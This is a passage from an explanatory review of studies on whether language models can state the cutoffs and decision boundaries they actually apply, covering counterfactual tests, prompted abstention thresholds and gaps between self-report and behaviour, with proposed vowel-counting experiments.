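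Agarwal also mixed 20 examples of the model listing its banned ingredients into the 900 training recipes. The average number it named stayed at 0.16, but when told in the question that it had been trained to avoid some ingredients, it named at least one for 43% of dishes, up from 19%. Plunkett and colleagues got a large improvement from 50 correct reports, but they used larger models and trained them on reports separately, after training them on the choices.

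But when Agarwal asked which ingredients the model would use in a particular dish, its answers predicted its recipes with 87.8% accuracy. Always predicting the more common outcome for each ingredient would have scored 77.4%. A similar question might reveal a cutoff that a model can't state. A researcher could ask whether it would say Yes to a text with three vowels, then four, then five, and find the limit from where its predictions change. This would work only if the model can predict its answer from a vowel count as well as it can from a text.

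### Small models and narrow training

Model size probably explains part of the difference between these studies. Llama 3.1 8B is small, and the Qwen3 models with 4 and 8 billion weights had negative faithfulness scores after the same kind of training that produced good reports in a 32-billion-weight model. GPT-4 also did better than GPT-3.5 on Treutlein and colleagues' questions about what the models had learned, even where it was no better at the training task. But size isn't a strict limit, because Qwen3-14B gave much better reports when its adapter was in the right layers.

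Narrow training may also matter. The models in the forum post were deliberately trained on a single format, and they often did noticeably worse on slight variations, such as inserting a number into a list that was already sorted. A model that can't apply its rule to a slightly different task may not have the rule in a form it can describe. Long training on chess moves also damaged the models' ability to say anything coherent about chess. Plunkett and colleagues' models, by contrast, learned 100 different kinds of choice. But breadth isn't enough on its own, since the small Qwen3 models also practised on 100 characters.

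A reader's comment under the post offers another explanation. A model may learn a rule either as a trait of the character it plays or as a habit of answering. According to Plunkett and colleagues, a study by Betley and colleagues (2025) found that models fine-tuned to make risky choices could describe themselves as risk-seeking. Risk-seeking is a familiar human trait, so the model can take its choices as a sign of what sort of person it is, but subtracting Greek letters isn't a trait people are known for. If the comment is right, a limit of four vowels should also be hard to report, while Macbeth's love of quiet should be easy. The experiments don't test this, and random weights such as −73 for ceiling height aren't a familiar trait either.

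### Before asking for the limit

A model trained on thresholds may not learn to use one. *Abstention Is Not Threshold Compliance* describes a model fine-tuned to answer a question only if its chance of being right was above a threshold given in the prompt. At 0.5, a threshold used in training, it answered 31% of questions. At 0.3, a new threshold, it should have answered at least as many, but it answered only 17%. At 0.75, adding "Keep your reply to a few words" raised the share of questions it answered from 1% to 93–94%. A second model, trained on four thresholds, also failed to adjust properly to new ones. The study concludes that the first model had learned which questions tend to be difficult, not how to apply a threshold. Any threshold such a model reported would therefore be a poor description of its behaviour.

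No one appears to have fine-tuned a model on a counting rule, measured its response curve and then asked for the limit without examples in the prompt. A small change to Plunkett and colleagues' design would make this possible. A researcher could give each of 100 characters a different limit, so that Macbeth accepts texts with more than four vowels and Thor those with more than nine, and compare the limit the model applies for each character with the one it states. The results should be reported as differences in counts rather than as a correlation. If every stated limit is two too high, the model has learned the limits but reports them with a constant offset. If the errors are large in both directions and have no relation to the limits, it is probably guessing.

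## Stated cutoffs and actual decisions outside rule-learning tests

A model can have a cutoff that nobody taught it with labelled examples. If a clinician asks whether a patient is at high risk of heart disease, the model's answer will switch from "low" to "high" at some blood pressure, which the model sets from its general knowledge. There is no hidden rule to work out, so a researcher can compare the model's stated cutoff with the blood pressure at which its answers change.

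### The smallest change that flips a decision

Mayne, Kearns and colleagues (2025), in *LLMs Don't Know Their Own Decision Boundaries*, asked seven models for counterfactuals, which are changed versions of an input that would have led the model to decide differently. (Mayne is also the first author of *A Positive Case for Faithfulness*, but here the models saw exact values, not bands.)

A counterfactual is valid if the model changes its decision when it sees the new input in a fresh conversation, and minimal if no smaller change would have worked. In a blog post also called *LLMs Don't Know Their Own Decision Boundaries*, Mayne gives the example of a man whose blood pressure is 135 and whom the model would rate as low risk at 110 or below. The counterfactual "I would have said low risk at 80" is valid but overshoots the boundary by 30, while "at 120" would be invalid. Only "at 110" is both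 valid and minimal, and it amounts to stating the cutoff.

The answer "at 80" is true but, like a qualitative paraphrase, imprecise, because it places the boundary only somewhere between 80 and 135. The answer "at 120" is wrong, and a doctor who relied on it might prescribe drugs that lower the patient's blood pressure without changing the model's decision.

To locate each model's boundary, Mayne and colleagues built three small datasets that contain every combination of two to four features, and had the model classify all of them. One asks whether a person earns more than $50,000, given an age from 17 to 96 and one of 24 levels of education. Another asks whether a house costs more than $1.5 million, given its area, bedrooms, bathrooms and floors. The third is about heart disease. The researchers measured the distance between two inputs a and b with m numeric features as

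d(a, b) = (1/m) Σ |aᵢ − bᵢ| / rangeᵢ

The excess distance is how much farther the model's counterfactual lies from the original input than the nearest input that would have changed the decision.

Suppose a model values a house with 2,000 square feet, two bedrooms, one bathroom and one floor at below $1.5 million, and would change its decision at 4,000 square feet if nothing else changed. Areas in the dataset range from 500 to 10,000 square feet, so this change has a distance of (2,000/9,500)/4, or 0.05. If the model instead offers the largest house in the dataset, with 10,000 square feet, five bedrooms, four bathrooms and four floors, the distance is 0.90. That house also changes the decision, but the excess distance is 0.85, and the answer reveals almost nothing about the area at which the decision changes.

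Mayne and colleagues found that when o3, an OpenAI reasoning model, had to turn a cheaper house into one above $1.5 million, it offered the largest possible house 46% of the time. All of o3's counterfactuals were valid, but their average excess distance was 0.16 for income, 0.42 for houses and 0.50 for heart disease. For income, an excess distance of 0.16 would equal about 25 years if all of it were in age.

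That prompt didn't ask for the smallest change, so overshooting wasn't a mistake. When a different prompt asked for the smallest change and explained how the researchers would measure distance, the models made changes that were too small. On the income dataset, average validity across the seven models fell from 97% to 36%. The share of answers that exactly matched a minimal counterfactual rose from 2.9% to 14.9% across all models and datasets, and no model got above 32% on any dataset.

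A model that estimated its boundary fairly accurately would still give some invalid answers. If it chose values just past its estimate and erred equally often in both directions, about half of its answers would fall short. The 36% validity rate is lower than that, and Llama 3.3 70B's rate on houses was only 15%, so the errors lean towards changing too little. How far the invalid answers fell short is unknown, because validity counts a miss by one year of age the same as a miss by thirty, and excess distance covers only valid answers. The valid answers look precise (o3's average excess distance was 0.01 to 0.02), but this is partly a selection effect, since a small change flips the decision only when the input was already near the boundary.

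Mayne and colleagues classified the income data again with 50 rewordings of the prompt, because an unstable boundary would make the task unfair. Of Llama's invalid answers, 91.4% stayed invalid under every rewording. Trouble with the distance formula can't explain the reasoning models' failures either, because those models picked the nearest of four inputs at least 98% of the time.

The researchers read DeepSeek-R1 70B's reasoning in 30 randomly chosen cases about houses. The model never tried to predict its own decision, and it often wrote as if another model had made the original one. When the researchers told it to predict its own decision for each candidate, validity rose only from 21.4% to 23.3%. Mayne thinks this is unsurprising because training rewards models for predicting the world and hardly ever for predicting themselves.

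More capable models did no better in this study, but its newest models date from 2025. The decision boundaries also depended on two or four features at once, which makes the smallest change that flips a decision harder to find than it would be with a limit on one count. Scores were best on income, the dataset with only two features.

### Putting the limit in the prompt

When the prompt states the limit, a model only has to apply it and doesn't need to identify its own boundary. The models in *Abstention Is Not Threshold Compliance* did this poorly. Raising the stated threshold by 0.40 moved the effective threshold by only 0.07 to 0.31 in OLMo 3 and SmolLM3.

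Each prompt contained the question, the model's own earlier answer, the probability that this answer was correct (from 20% to 95%), and the threshold. The model then chose between giving that answer and abstaining. The effective threshold is the cutoff the model actually applied to the stated probabilities. The table shows the finished version of three models.

| Model | Stated threshold 0.50 | Stated threshold 0.75 | Stated threshold 0.90 |
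|---|---|---|---|
| OLMo 3 | 0.55 | 0.64 | 0.68 |
| SmolLM3 | 0.40 | 0.55 | 0.62 |
| Tulu 3 | 0.11 | 0.07 | 0.05 |

In these finished versions, the effective threshold rose by 0.13 for OLMo 3 and 0.22 for SmolLM3. The extremes of 0.07 and 0.31 come from earlier training stages of the same two models. Tulu 3's threshold moved in the wrong direction, although its values are extrapolations below the lowest probability in the prompts. A fourth model, OLMo 2, made decisions that hardly changed with the stated probability, so its thresholds mean little.

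The fitted curves were also shallow. When the prompt puts the chance that OLMo 3's answer is right at 80%, the curves predict that the model will give that answer about 76% of the time with a 50% threshold and about 64% of the time with a 90% threshold. A model that followed the instruction would always answer at the 50% threshold and never at the 90% threshold.

SmolLM3's choices depended about as much on its own estimate of whether the answer was right as on the probability in the prompt, so its errors may not come only from misapplying the threshold. OLMo 3 relied almost entirely on the stated probability, so its results are clearer evidence of a failure to apply the threshold. On a scale where 0 means ignoring the threshold and 1 means following it exactly, the Tulu 3 models scored 0.03 to 0.05 in this test but 0.30 to 0.51 when the prompt left out the question and answer. They could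 compare two percentages to some extent, but did so much less when the prompt included their own answer.

Models that applied a limit to a number in the prompt didn't necessarily apply it to their own confidence either. Qwen3-14B scored 0.46 on the same scale. But when it had to answer questions or abstain without being told how likely it was to be right, raising the threshold from 0.50 to 0.90 increased its abstention rate by only 3.4 percentage points.

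The abstention rate depended far more on the rest of the prompt than on the stated threshold. At a threshold of 0.75, adding an instruction to reply only with an answer or "I abstain" raised the average abstention rate of the 12 main models from 20% to 91%. With that instruction in place, raising the threshold from 0.50 to 0.90 lowered the rate by 0.8 percentage points. Someone who saw only the 91% figure might conclude that the models were following a strict threshold.

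### One limit in three wordings

Smolin and Wilder (2026), in *Beliefs and Behavior in Language Models*, got better results from a more capable model. They gave nine models 500 cases in each of three areas: screening patients for kidney disease, finding the werewolf in a party game of hidden roles, and forecasting the results of social science experiments. Each prompt expressed a limit in one of three ways. For kidney disease, a limit of 20% could appear as

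- an instruction to screen the patient if the probability of disease is at least 20%
- a statement that missing a sick patient costs four times as much as screening a healthy one
- a bet that gains four points if the patient has the disease and loses one if not.

These are equivalent for anyone who maximises the expected result. If p is the probability of disease and the bet gains r points, accepting it pays on average when

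rp − (1 − p) > 0, which means p > 1/(r + 1)

The researchers set the gain r to 2, 4, 9 and 19 points, which gives limits of 33.3%, 20%, 10% and 5%, respectively.

The study estimated a model's degree of belief in each case, z, from its answers to 16 different prompts. It then fitted a response curve over z to the model's decisions under each wording and used the curve to find the cutoff the model applied. Results are plotted for Gemma 3 4B, Qwen3 32B and GPT-5.6 Terra. GPT-5.6 Terra's cutoffs were the closest to the instructions and varied little with the wording. The weaker models' cutoffs were further from the instructions, and these models often required a higher probability to accept a bet than to act on an equivalent threshold.

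A trend across three models that the researchers picked as representative is suggestive at most, and this study differs from the previous one in more than model size. Smolin and Wilder told every model to write its reasoning before deciding, so a model could write "about 12%, which is above 10%" and act on that comparison. In the test with OLMo 3 and Tulu 3, the models had to pick an option immediately. But reasoning can't be the whole explanation, because Gemma 3 4B and Qwen3 32B also reasoned first.

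The scale of z also comes partly from the model's own statements, because the method ties z to the probabilities the model gives when asked. If a model doubled every probability it stated and also decided using the doubled figures, its limits would look perfect. The result shows that a capable model's decisions fit its stated probabilities and the stated limit. For the best models, a single stated probability recovered over 90% of the predictive performance that all the other answers provided together. A stated number can therefore be very informative about decisions, at least when it describes a case and not the model's own rule.

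### A threshold that no one stated

GPT-4o also has a threshold when the prompt doesn't give one. In *Causal Evidence that Language Models use Confidence to Drive Behavior*, Kumaran, Daw and colleagues (2026) asked it 1,000 factual questions with four options each and recorded the probability it assigned to its chosen option. They then asked the same questions with a fifth option, to abstain. In the prompt, they warned that it was better to be safe than sorry and that some questions might have no correct answer, although all of them had one.

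GPT-4o abstained on 56.6% of the questions. The fitted curve puts the switch at a confidence of about 77%, with a width of 20 percentage points:

P(abstain) = 1 / (1 + exp((confidence − 77)/20))

This limit is soft. The model abstains 73% of the time at 57% confidence and 24% of the time at 100%. If it said "I answer when I'm more than 77% sure", it would therefore give the correct midpoint, but many of its individual decisions would not follow that rule.

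The 77% threshold is also on the researchers' adjusted scale. GPT-4o's raw probabilities are too extreme, so Kumaran and colleagues divided the underlying scores by 4.1 to make the probabilities match how often the model was right. In a choice between two options, an adjusted 77% corresponds to a raw probability of about 99%. If GPT-4o gave its threshold as 99%, a grader would have to decide which scale that figure was on before marking it wrong. The researchers didn't ask GPT-4o for its threshold, so the experiment can't show whether the model can state it correctly.

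In a later phase, the prompt did contain a threshold, from 0% to 100%. According to *Abstention Is Not Threshold Compliance*, the large models abstained more as the threshold rose, but GPT-4o abstained on 47% of questions even at 10%. The most likely of four options must have a probability of at least 25%, so if that probability is the measure of confidence, GPT-4o should never have abstained at that threshold. Gemma 3 27B barely reacted to the prompt used for GPT-4o, so Kumaran and colleagues wrote 20 paraphrases and kept the one that made Gemma abstain every time at a threshold of 100%. Its results therefore show its behaviour under a favourable wording.

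They also changed Gemma's internal confidence by adding a pattern to its activations. Gemma's abstention rate was 66.5% when they pushed confidence down hardest and 7.0% when they pushed it up hardest. They estimated that about two-thirds of the effect came from changing the confidence and about a quarter from changing how Gemma turned confidence into a decision. The same kind of analysis could help distinguish a shifted count from a shifted cutoff in a vowel rule.

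### Models that call themselves wordy

In *An LLM-Native Psychometric Instrument Reveals a Self-Report–Behavior Gap Across 25 Models*, Contreras (2026) had each model rate statements about its habits 30 times on a five-point scale, then collected 100 replies per model to ordinary requests. The models' self-rated verbosity correlated only weakly with the average word count of their replies (r = 0.12).

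The 95% interval runs from −0.23 to +0.47, so the data are compatible with wordier models describing themselves as slightly terser, with no relation, and with a moderate relation in which self-description accounts for 22% of the variation in length. More replies per model wouldn't narrow the interval much, because the sample consists of 25 models. Narrowing it to about 0.10 on either side would take nearly 400 models.

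The questionnaire also measured something other than length, since its verbosity score covers disclaimers, preambles and unrequested offers of help, all of which a model can add to a short reply. People's ratings of the same habit correlated with the models' own scores at 0.40, with an even wider interval (−0.18 to +0.70). People's ratings did correlate with word count (0.44), so length is related to the trait.

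Contreras also described situations and had the models choose what they would do. For the same tendencies, the ranking of models based on these choices was unrelated to the ranking based on direct statements (average correlation −0.07), even though each model's scores on the direct statements were very stable when Contreras repeated them. None of the statements required a model to give a number of words, so the study doesn't test whether a model could report one.

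### What carries over to a vowel rule

Blood pressures, floor areas and stated probabilities appear in the prompt as numbers, so miscounting can't explain why a model misjudges its own boundary on them. A vowel rule also requires the model to count correctly, so models could do at least as badly there. But a limit on one count is simpler than a boundary that depends on four features of a house.

Confidence is a poorer substitute for a vowel count because nobody can look up its true value, whereas "banana bread" has five vowels however the model reasons, and a researcher can check whether the model counts five. In the study of GPT-4o, the probability of the chosen option and the confidence the model expressed in words each helped to predict when it abstained, so neither captured its confidence completely. Confidence also changes as a model reasons. Smolin and Wilder had two models reason about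 a case several times and asked for a probability several times after each piece of reasoning. About half of the variation in the answers came from differences in the reasoning. A model that abstains at the wrong moments may therefore be applying the wrong limit, or it may be applying the right limit to a confidence that the researcher has measured badly.

Researchers could therefore get a clearer result by repeating the threshold test with vowels. They would tell a model to answer Yes to texts with more than four vowels, measure its response curve, then change the instruction to "more than eight" and measure again. If the model followed both instructions exactly, its cutoff would move by four. If the cutoff moved by the same fraction as in OLMo 3 and SmolLM3, the shift would be between 0.7 and 3.1. Such a result would also affect how to test a learned rule, since a fresh copy of the model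 would mislabel texts even when given an accurate statement of the rule.

Counterfactuals would also suit a vowel rule, because they show where a model places its cutoff without asking it for a number. Suppose a model answers Yes to texts with more than four vowels. A researcher gives it texts with one, two, three and four vowels and asks for the smallest change to each that would turn its No into a Yes. If the model's edits reflect its actual cutoff, every edited text will have five vowels. If they reflect a mistaken cutoff of "more than six", every edited text will have seven. But if the model makes only a slight change, as the models in Mayne and colleagues' study tended to do, it will add one vowel to each text and be right only when it started from four.
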